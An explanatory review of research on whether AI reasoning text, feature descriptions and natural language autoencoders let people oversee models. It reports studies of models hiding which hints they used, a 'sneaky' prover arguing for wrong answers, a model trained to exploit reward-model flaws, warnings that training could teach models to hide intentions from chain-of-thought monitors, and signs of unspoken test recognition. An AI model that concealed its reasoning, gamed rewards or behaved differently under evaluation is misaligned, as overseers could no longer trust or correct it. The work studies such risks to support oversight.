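
The helpful prover, which was trained to write checkable solutions, gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the other model.

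The likely cause is that the model has to use the same text to solve the problem and to explain the solution. A model solves problems better when it can reason in whatever form works best, but a reader wants a short, orderly argument. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using different models for solving and explaining, partly because training a model's own reasoning text to satisfy a checker might also teach the model to hide what it is doing.

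Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They first train a solver only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution to make it easier to check, but must keep the same final answer. The verifier's opponent is a sneaky translator, which is given the true answer and must write a convincing case for a different one.

They tested this on 1,024 school arithmetic problems with Llama 2, a model from 2023, as solver and translator.

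| System | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. The comparison with the ordinary game is less reliable, because Kim and Lee's version of that game lost far more accuracy than Kirchner and colleagues' version did. Kim and Lee note that the prover in their version could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the loss.

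Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution. This is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, because the translator could discard the solver's method, invent a tidier one, and still meet the definition.

Ideally, a translator's rewriting would also make the solver's mistakes easier to see, but the reward doesn't encourage this. When the solver is wrong, a translation that keeps its answer loses points equal to its score if it scores above average, and two points if it scores below average. Kim and Lee standardised the scores within groups of four translations, so no score could exceed about 1.7. A convincing translation of a wrong answer therefore always lost less than an unconvincing one.

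They left tests with people to later work. They infer better legibility from translations becoming shorter and more structured, but their own example shows why that isn't enough. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator states that yesterday's number is 42, works out that today's is 126, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same two steps and gives the answer as 126.

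A reader with a few seconds might prefer the sneaky version, because its answer is the last number calculated, while 168 appears without explanation. Before training, the translator's version was wordy but included the line 42 + 126 = 168. Training removed the one step a person would need to check, though this is only one example on a very easy problem.

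## Reading a model's reasoning text

Most leading models now write intermediate text, called reasoning text or chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a ready-made explanation of the answer. The model restates the problem, tries an approach, breaks off with a "Wait", rechecks a sum and settles on a result, much as a person might while thinking aloud. A loan officer who wants to know why a model refused an application might reasonably expect to find the reason there.

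Developers mainly reward models for right answers, and models write reasoning text because it makes right answers more likely. Developers don't train models to write this text for human overseers, so it works as an explanation only if it reflects the computation behind the answer and is clear enough for a person to follow.

Reasoning text can be easy to follow and still leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. Models also evidently benefit from some text that people cannot read. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) found stretches of apparent nonsense in otherwise sensible reasoning, and models did considerably worse when he removed them.

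Length is a further obstacle. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averaged over 15,000 tokens per mathematical question. That is about 11,000 words, or 47 minutes of reading at an ordinary speed.

### Guessing which sentence mattered

To follow how a model reached its answer, a reader has to see which earlier sentences led to the later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They first established the real dependences by deleting sentences:

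1. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, each solved 15 school arithmetic problems. The researchers split the 30 reasoning texts into sentences.
2. They picked a target sentence and deleted one earlier sentence, leaving the problem and everything else in place.
3. The model wrote the target sentence again. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so only the deletion could change the result.
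4. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning, on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or less meant that the target depended on the deleted sentence, and 8 or more meant that it did not. The researchers ignored cases in between.

Participants then saw a problem, the reasoning up to a target sentence, and four marked sentences. They had to pick the one whose deletion would change the target. As a hint, they saw how the replacement sentence began.

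In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The replacement began "So first, maybe I should find". The options were:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
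- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C. Without that sentence, the model wrote about what to work out first instead of stating the length of a sprint. B is tempting because it is the only option that contains the number 60, but the model could still find that number in the problem. A careful reader might have narrowed the choice to C and D, since both introduce a breakdown of the problem, but probably could not have chosen between them.

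The 80 participants, all native English speakers with degrees, each answered 50 such questions. They got 29 percent right on average, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the best participant scored 48 percent. People who took longer over a question did no better, and neither did people with a scientific background or experience with AI. On half of the questions, at least 50 percent of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40 percent of the time.

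Participants scored 38 percent on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21 percent on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that people followed cues that led them to the wrong sentences.

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text should be investigated, not taken at face value. Their results support this, but deleting a single sentence is a narrow test of what a model relies on. If a text states a fact twice, deleting either statement leaves the other, so neither counts as a cause even when the model needs the fact. In a question about sheep, for example, most participants picked the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The target sentence did use that fact, but the sentence just before it repeated the fact, so deleting the earlier statement changed nothing. These participants correctly identified what the model needed and were wrong only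 about the effect of the deletion.

The test also looked only at the next sentence. A deletion that made the model present its steps in a different order would count as a change, even if the model reached the same answer by the same method. The loan officer needs to know whether the postcode changed the decision, not how one sentence affected the next. To test that, she would need someone to remove the postcode from both the reasoning text and the application, then check whether the model still refused the loan.

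### What readers like and what they catch

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people what they thought of reasoning text and of three possible replacements. Each of 100 participants read five questions about the timing of events in people's lives, with a model's answers and one type of reasoning:

- raw reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1,
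- summaries of that text, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o-mini to keep under 100 words,
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after the fact, with the raw text and the answer in front of it, or
- correct reasoning that a program had assembled from the relevant facts.

The table gives ratings out of five. High ratings are better in the first three rows and worse in the last two.

| | Raw text | Summary | Explanation after the fact | Verified correct reasoning |
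|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People liked the raw text least on every measure. The workload figures need some caution, because the paper reports a gap in mental demand of nearly two points on a five-point scale between raw text and summaries, yet says the difference was not statistically significant. A gap that large should have been easy to detect with 25 people in each group.

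The researchers also trained four small models on each type of reasoning. Three of the four were most accurate when trained on the raw text. The verified reasoning, which people rated highest, was among the least useful for training, and summaries and explanations fell in between. Bhambri and colleagues therefore recommend keeping reasoning text for the model's use and writing separate explanations for people, much as Kim and Lee separated the solver from the translator.

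However, these ratings don't test understanding, because nobody had to find a mistake or predict what the model would do next. The row on gaps shows how little a rating can establish. A short summary leaves out most of a long text, yet people rated summaries as much more complete than the text they came from. They could judge only whether the sentences in front of them connected smoothly.

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) measured opinions and performance. Eighty people checked four arithmetic solutions by Llama 3.3, two of which were wrong. One group read ordinary step-by-step solutions, and the other read solutions that gave the goal, premises and partial result of each step. People in the second group could also click on a step to highlight the earlier ones it used.

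| | Structured steps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who spotted at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

(The last row is inferred from the group sizes in the paper.)

The difference in correct judgements was not statistically significant, unlike the differences in ratings, so the study doesn't show that structure made people worse at checking. But it found no improvement either, even though people rated the structured solutions higher. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits of structure. The structured solutions were about three times as long, although some of that was markup that the interface hid. Readers could check each step separately, but anyone looking for a mistake still had to read every step.

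### Having a weaker model read it

Researchers often ask a model to judge readability instead. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a paper on training a trillion-parameter reasoning model, includes a prompt for judging which of two reasoning texts a human reader would find more comprehensible. The judge considers whether the steps follow from one another, whether the links between them are explicit, and whether the text is free of false claims. The last criterion lowers the comprehensibility rating of a clear text that contains an error, even though an overseer could easily correct such a text. None of the criteria covers how long the text takes to read.

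A more informative method is to test whether a weaker model can use the text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) did this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* with 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 open models. The texts covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The researchers gave two much smaller models a problem and the opening of a stronger model's reasoning, let the smaller models continue from there, and recorded whether they reached the right answer. They repeated this with longer and longer openings.

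The main score is the weak models' average accuracy over all the openings:

F = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) ÷ n

where a₁ is their accuracy with the shortest opening and aₙ their accuracy with the whole text. Suppose a weak model gets 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of problems right after reading a quarter, half, three quarters and all of model A's text. Model A scores 50 percent. If the figures for model B are 10, 10, 10 and 90, it scores 30. Model B's complete text is slightly more useful, but the weak model gets no help from it until the end.

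A text that gave away the answer in its first line would do very well on this score, so the researchers added a second one:

S = −Σ h(x) log h(x) ÷ log n

Here h(x) is the share of texts for which the weak model first gets the answer right at point x. S is 1 if these first correct answers are spread evenly over all the points and 0 if they all come at the same point, such as the first line.

Models that solved more problems tended to be less useful to weaker models, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.39). The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the best-performing models rank lowest for usefulness. This fits gpt-oss-120b, which solved 81 percent of the problems and came 11th of 12 on the main score, and to a lesser degree gpt-oss-20b, which solved 76 percent and came ninth. But the next most accurate models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, solved 70 percent each and came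 first and third.

The main score helped predict how well weak models could check the reasoning for errors. In mathematics, a weak model that flagged a text as wrong was right more often when the text came from a high-scoring model (the rank correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers had planted). In the logic puzzles, the weak model raised fewer false alarms on high-scoring texts but caught no more of the errors. In science, no relationship remained once the researchers controlled for length, probably because a small model doesn't know enough science to check the facts.

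Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that legibility for people may differ from legibility for weak models, and length is a good reason to expect this. Longer texts tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). The second-ranked model, OpenReasoning-32B, wrote 5,716 tokens on average, which would take a person about 18 minutes to read. Gemma-3-12B ranked seventh with 686 tokens, which would take about two minutes. A weak model could read both texts, but an overseer with ten minutes per case could finish only Gemma's.

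### How training can change the language

Reasoning text may also become harder to read as training continues. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study language drift, in which a model's wording moves away from ordinary human usage. They reproduce part of GPT-5's internal reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The excerpt includes fragments with no obvious meaning, such as "Ear illusions".

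They compare two kinds of training. In imitation training, a model learns to reproduce example solutions, including the reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it gets a reward whenever its final answer is correct, whatever the reasoning looks like. Sullivan and Koller define drift, for a given problem, as

drift = Σ P(t) × log(P(t) ÷ M(t))

and average it over problems. Here t is a possible piece of reasoning together with its answer, P(t) is the probability that a person would write it, and M(t) is the probability that the model would. Drift grows without limit as the model stops writing something that people do write. They prove that imitation training puts a ceiling on drift and that rewarding only the answer does not. This shows that such training permits drift, not that it always causes it.

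Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They infer that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance, but they haven't tested this experimentally, and the proof doesn't support it. Their definition of drift covers a model's answers as well as its reasoning. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never did would have enormous drift even if it reasoned in flawless English. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts as drift.

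Some practical evidence suggests a trade-off between readability and performance. When DeepSeek penalised one of its models for mixing languages, the reasoning became more readable but performance fell. OpenAI's prover-verifier game also reduced accuracy, but neither case shows that these losses are unavoidable.

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school arithmetic, using imitation and reinforcement learning, with five runs of each. Three other small models then predicted the trained model's answer from part of its reasoning, without the question. For Llama and Gemma, the predictions were less accurate after reinforcement learning than after imitation. For Qwen, accuracy was almost the same after either method.

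Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems. Before training, it gave a correct answer 61 percent of the time but often kept writing afterwards, so a large part of what it had to learn was to stop. Llama and Gemma started at 8 and 3 percent and had to learn a new task. If drift does come from learning new tasks, it should be worst where developers push models beyond their current abilities, which is also where overseers will most want to read the reasoning. But three small models and one set of problems are weak evidence for that conclusion.

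The design may also exaggerate the drift. The models trained by imitation learned from solutions written for people, which could have made their reasoning unusually easy to follow. The readers never saw the question, so text that left out facts from it would look illegible to them, though an overseer who had the question might follow it easily.

In a second test, models that had gone through the same training read each other's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the readers again did worse after reinforcement learning than after imitation, which suggests that each training run changed the reasoning in a different way. A developer can't assume, then, that a model trained the same way will read the reasoning reliably. All the readers were models, so the tests don't show how hard people would have found any of these texts.

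### Summaries add a second author

A summary solves the problem of length. A person can read 100 words in about 25 seconds, while 15,000 tokens of reasoning text would take 47 minutes. A summary can also put odd wording into plain English.

Felder and colleagues built a tool that uses a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to divide DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into phases, label them and summarise each in a sentence. Readers can click through to the exact text. In a trial with 18 people, participants described DeepSeek-R1's strategy more accurately and with less effort when they used the tool than when they read the raw text. This is better evidence than a rating, because participants had to show some understanding. But the summaries already described the strategy, so participants could have done well partly by repeating them.

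An example from Felder and colleagues shows how a summariser can misrepresent a model's reasoning. The model has to work out how much more money Betty needs for a $100 wallet, and it soon reaches the right answer, $5. It then repeats the same sums, rereads the question and writes the sums as an equation. The summary says the model "rigorously verified" the answer. One of the labels for this passage is "Correction", which the tool's definitions reserve for fixing something, although the model had found nothing to fix. A reader who saw only the summary would think the model had caught a mistake.

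Omissions are harder to notice than exaggerations. Suppose the reasoning behind a loan refusal runs to 200 sentences, one of which gives the postcode as a reason, and the summariser drops it as a minor detail. The loan officer sees a paragraph about debts. If she checks ten sentences of the original at random, she has a 5 percent chance of finding the one about the postcode. She would know to search for the word only if she already suspected it mattered. A summariser may also remove contradictions, which often alerted readers to false explanations in Si and colleagues' fact-checking study.

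An overseer couldn't check the raw reasoning of many commercial models. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers' interfaces return only summaries of the reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues note that even for the open gpt-oss models, OpenAI intends people to read a summary rather than the raw text.

Researchers at the leading developers have cautioned that the raw reasoning text may not stay useful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called monitoring it a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety and warned that further reinforcement learning might make the text less legible. That year, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI also warned that training a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning text could teach it to hide them.

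For now, reasoning text is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If the text gives the postcode as the reason for a refusal, the loan officer has good grounds to stop the decision and investigate. But the model may use the postcode without mentioning it, so she learns very little if the text leaves it out.

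## Plain-language descriptions of a network's internal activity

If the reasoning text leaves out the postcode, the loan officer might ask the bank's engineers to look inside the network. They would find activations, each of which is the list of numbers inside the network at one point of its computation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use because it is tiny, the list has 768 numbers, and the model produces a new list for every token at each of its 12 layers. None of these numbers simply stands for "postcode", and a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things.

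These lists have to be translated into words before an overseer can use them. Language models now write most of the translations and, in most of the research, also test them.

### Labelling one feature at a time

Engineers often begin with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. These patterns, called features, are often easier to interpret than neurons. One might respond to chocolate in recipes, for example. Training doesn't supply names for the features, so someone still has to work out what each one responds to. OpenAI automated this step for neurons in 2023, and later methods follow much the same plan:

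1. Run the network on a large collection of texts and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model the texts with the most activity and ask it for a short description.
3. Give a model the description and ask it to predict the feature's activity on a set of texts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the real activity.

Real tests involve predicting a number for every token. In the invented example below, each text gets a single number, and the description is "mentions of debts and payments".

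| Text | Real activity (a) | Predicted activity (p) |
|---|---|---|
| She owes the bank $4,000 | 8 | 8 |
| They owe two months' rent | 6 | 8 |
| The court fined him $200 | 0 | 4 |
| The lake turns green in summer | 0 | 0 |
| He owes his success to his teacher | 6 | 0 |

The score is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages, both 4. The top line comes to 32 and the two sums below it to 56 and 64, so r = 32 ÷ √3,584, or 0.53. A score of 1 would mean the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activity.

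The feature responds to the word "owe". A model given that description might predict 8, 8, 0, 0 and 8, which would score 0.98. Without the sentence about the teacher, the debt description would have scored 0.89 and looked quite good. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rank the evidence for a description. The weakest is a label that fits a few selected texts. Correct predictions on unseen texts are stronger, and the strongest evidence includes texts chosen to expose a description that is only nearly right.

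The score tests simulatability for one small part of a network, with a model making the predictions. It doesn't show whether a person could make the same predictions, or whether the feature affects what the network does. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some features responded strongly to particular names, but after Munigety switched off fifteen of them at once, the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on 98 percent of prompts. Likewise, the loan officer could have a perfect description of a postcode feature without knowing whether the postcode changed the decision.

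Automated scores can also mislead in aggregate. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which features from untrained networks with random weights scored about as well in several settings as features from trained networks.

### Passing the test without the description

Predicting every token takes a lot of compute, so many developers use an easier test called fuzzing. A model reads the description and a short text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that a simple rule can do very well on this test without using the description.

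Chen examined 1,001 stored tests of 500 GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia, a public website for such descriptions. The site had cut the matching texts to 17 tokens, usually with the strongest activity in the middle. The marks on these texts almost always included the middle token, while the marks on non-matching texts almost never did. A rule that answered yes whenever the middle token was marked scored 97.9 percent. The language models that had read the descriptions scored 83.8 percent. (Both figures average the accuracy on matching and non-matching texts.)

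The 97.9 percent is less certain than it looks because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the site's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks on non-matching texts were instead placed at random, the rule would score 88.0 percent and no longer reliably beat the models. But another rule, which only counts the marks, scored 96.9 percent regardless of where they were placed.

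OpenAI's original data have a different weakness, because they list the texts with the most activity first. A rule that predicts activity in the first five texts and none in the rest had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. Chen devised the rule after seeing the data, so the comparison slightly favors it.

This does not mean that the language models used the shortcuts. In the few fuzzing items where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. But a high score could come from the description or from how the test was built. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the description, and also testing with descriptions shuffled between features. On ordinary text cut at random points, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with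 shuffled ones, so the descriptions do contain information, although 0.331 is a modest correlation.

Another option is to leave descriptions out of the test. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed readers five short texts, four of which activated a feature, and asked them to find the one that did not. The human readers, who were the researchers themselves, were right 65 percent of the time across 56 features and 78 percent of the time on texts with the strongest activity, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the features correlated closely with theirs (0.84), though the features were generally easier for people than for the model.

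This is useful evidence that a model can substitute for a person on this task. However, the people were experts who had designed the test, and the network had only 135 million parameters. The test also measures whether a feature has a pattern that a person can recognise, not whether a sentence conveys that pattern. Five 32-token texts take about 30 seconds to read, so an overseer with hundreds of active features to consider would much prefer a sentence.

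### Reading a circuit by hand

A list of active features doesn't show how they combine to produce an answer. Researchers call a group of features that work together a circuit, and they draw it as an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that a "Texas" feature became active as a step toward the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

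The swap makes this explanation convincing. If the label "Texas" had been wrong, or the feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should not have produced Sacramento. Some doubt remains because the features belong to a substitute network that engineers trained to imitate the original, though the changed answer came from the original network.

Šekrst and Geld point out that each graph takes a lot of human work. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding a circuit took a few hours, even for prompts tens of words long. At that rate, a specialist could get through two or three short prompts in a working day. This may be acceptable for a researcher with one important question, but a benefits officer has a few minutes per case.

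### Turning an activation into text and back

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this difficulty as a motive for a newer method, since the outputs of the earlier tools are themselves complicated. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

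1. The verbalizer receives an activation at the place where a word would normally enter, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and turns them back into a list of numbers.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when this list is close to the original activation, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

Training tries to make the following error as small as possible:

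L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the text and R(z) is the reconstructor's list. The double bars with the square mean that you subtract the lists number by number, square each difference and add up the squares. If an activation had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstructor produced 0.8 and 0.6, the error would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

To make the error easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with L₀, the error from always guessing the average activation:

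share of variation recovered = 1 − L ÷ L₀

With L = 0.08 and L₀ = 0.40, the share is 0.8. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages and guessed what a language model would be tracking at the end of each one. A penalty then kept the verbalizer's wording close to this starting point. So the descriptions are readable largely because the verbalizer first learned to imitate another model's guesses.

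Anthropic's autoencoders describe whatever they pick out in an activation, whereas an activation oracle answers a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train oracles on activations for which they already know the answer, for instance because an earlier instruction determined it. This would be more convenient for an overseer with a specific question, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10 percent in either direction. Their oracles also confidently invented answers. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. A question can also suggest its own answer. If someone asks whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle may say yes because that sounds plausible.

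### What the descriptions found in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the autoencoders to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian before the word "vodka", the first obvious clue in the prompt, and long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

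In another case, they rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on its own answer, and an attribution graph supported this. In both cases, they got a hypothesis from the descriptions and confirmed it with other evidence.

The largest test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, such as a bias toward chocolate in recipes. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. With the descriptions, the agent could find the root cause of the model's behavior without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed, but it did not find significantly more of the model's individual quirks. When the agent could search only the pretraining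 texts, which included the documents that had taught the model about these flaws, it found them quickly and the descriptions gave it no advantage. Another Claude model graded the agent's reports, after two of the researchers had graded 22 by hand to set the standard.

Anthropic also uses the descriptions to look for signs that a model has recognised a test without saying so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions indicated a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of responses on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. The share of flagged responses fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

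Šekrst and Geld accept that the measure responds to some difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't accept that the difference must be a belief about being tested. An activation that responded only to artificial-sounding prompts would produce the same pattern. They also point out that it is hardest to follow the usual advice, to treat a description as a hypothesis and confirm it some other way, when it matters most. Engineers can check the training data for faulty Russian examples, but they have no independent record of a model's hidden aims.

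### Text that rebuilds the activation and is still false

Many of the statements in these descriptions are wrong even about the text that the model has just read. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a passage that gives the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description calls him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The paper reports that between 76 and 93 percent of claims from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models were unsupported or contradicted by the source text.

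A language model made those judgements using a strict measure. Even a correct report that a model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" would count as unsupported unless the source text implied it. But the invented names show that many of the errors are real.

More training doesn't solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They had some reason to expect it to fall, because removing true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and bad writing increased as the reconstruction improved, but the descriptions also became more informative. A model that read only a description from one of the released autoencoders could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of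 the time.

These results are compatible because a description can identify an activation without being accurate about it. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to work. If so, replacing the part about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would leave the reconstruction just as good. "Kristopher Ellis" may help the reconstructor in much the same way, by indicating that the passage concerns somebody's real name.

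In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions, one at a time, to test how much the details matter. Only about 2 percent of the changes made the reconstruction of the activation noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information that Dingeto knew was in the activation. Still, the reconstruction seems to depend more on the general subject than on particular facts, since it held up under paraphrasing but failed when the content words were removed.

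*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) directly compared a reconstructor's ability to match a description to its activation with its ability to detect one changed claim. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into numbers and compared them with the real activation. It picked the right description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, it picked the original only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than chance.

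Denamganaï argues that a human overseer would do no better, since the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and had access to the activation. However, the experiment treats the original description as true. Lek and colleagues judged 93 percent of the claims from the released Qwen autoencoder to be unsupported or false, and Denamganaï also used a released autoencoder built on Qwen. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, with no right answer. The 320 correct choices are more reliable evidence, but they show only that the description belongs to the right conversation.

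A description could also succeed by summarising the input, which an overseer can read without any special tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw verbalizers quote sentences from the input, and they acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their accuracy tests. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) cite a more worrying result from Karvonen and colleagues. Given the transcript, autoencoders and several similar tools gave no further help in predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The loan officer needs to know whether changing the postcode would have such an effect.

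Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of a model's activations can reveal some information that the model could not easily report from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book and a writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either. For questions like these, an overseer might learn more by asking a stronger model to read the original text.

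### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

One remedy is to reward true statements. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a blend of activations from earlier in the text. For the last 50 rounds of training, they rewarded the verbalizer for true claims and penalized it for false ones, using a language model to check the claims against the text. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Such descriptions contain fewer false claims but give an overseer less information.

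The test closest to the loan officer's problem was to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and these changes did not improve results on it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Early in ordinary training, the verbalizer got better at naming the technique behind a mathematical answer. It then got worse while the reconstruction kept improving, so a developer who watched only the reconstruction error would miss the decline.

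Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that rules out east and west halves the possibilities, but north and south average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the usual reward does not increase. In Flow-NLA, their version, the reconstructor also receives a blurred copy of the activation, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward for text that helps to sharpen it. On three open models, the descriptions kept most of their gains in usefulness, while false claims increased less than under the usual training. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that this reward can still favour unsupported wording.

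Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations. A simple program called a probe can then check the description's claims about those facts. In a 160-million-parameter model, the probe scored a true claim above a false one 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without the special training. The probe still worked when an adversary edited the descriptions to hide false claims from the reconstructor. The verbalizer was much less reliable, and its descriptions of the chosen facts were correct only 44 to 46 percent of the time. Developers would have to alter the model they wanted to inspect and choose the facts in advance, so the method suits checking for a known worry, such as the postcode, better than an open investigation.

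### The time it takes to read them

None of these three repairs was tested for whether people could use the improved descriptions. The evaluations used language models to judge the claims, reconstructors to compare the activations, and probes to check the facts. In Anthropic's work, two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions for signs that the model had recognised it was being tested, and they agreed with the automatic grader 97 percent of the time. This supports using the grader to sort descriptions, but it doesn't show whether a person can tell a true description from a false one.

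Models read these descriptions partly because there is so much text. Each description is about 500 tokens, or 375 words, and takes a person roughly a minute and a half to read. At one description per token, an agent's log of 10,000 tokens would produce 3.75 million words, which would take about 260 hours to read at an ordinary speed.

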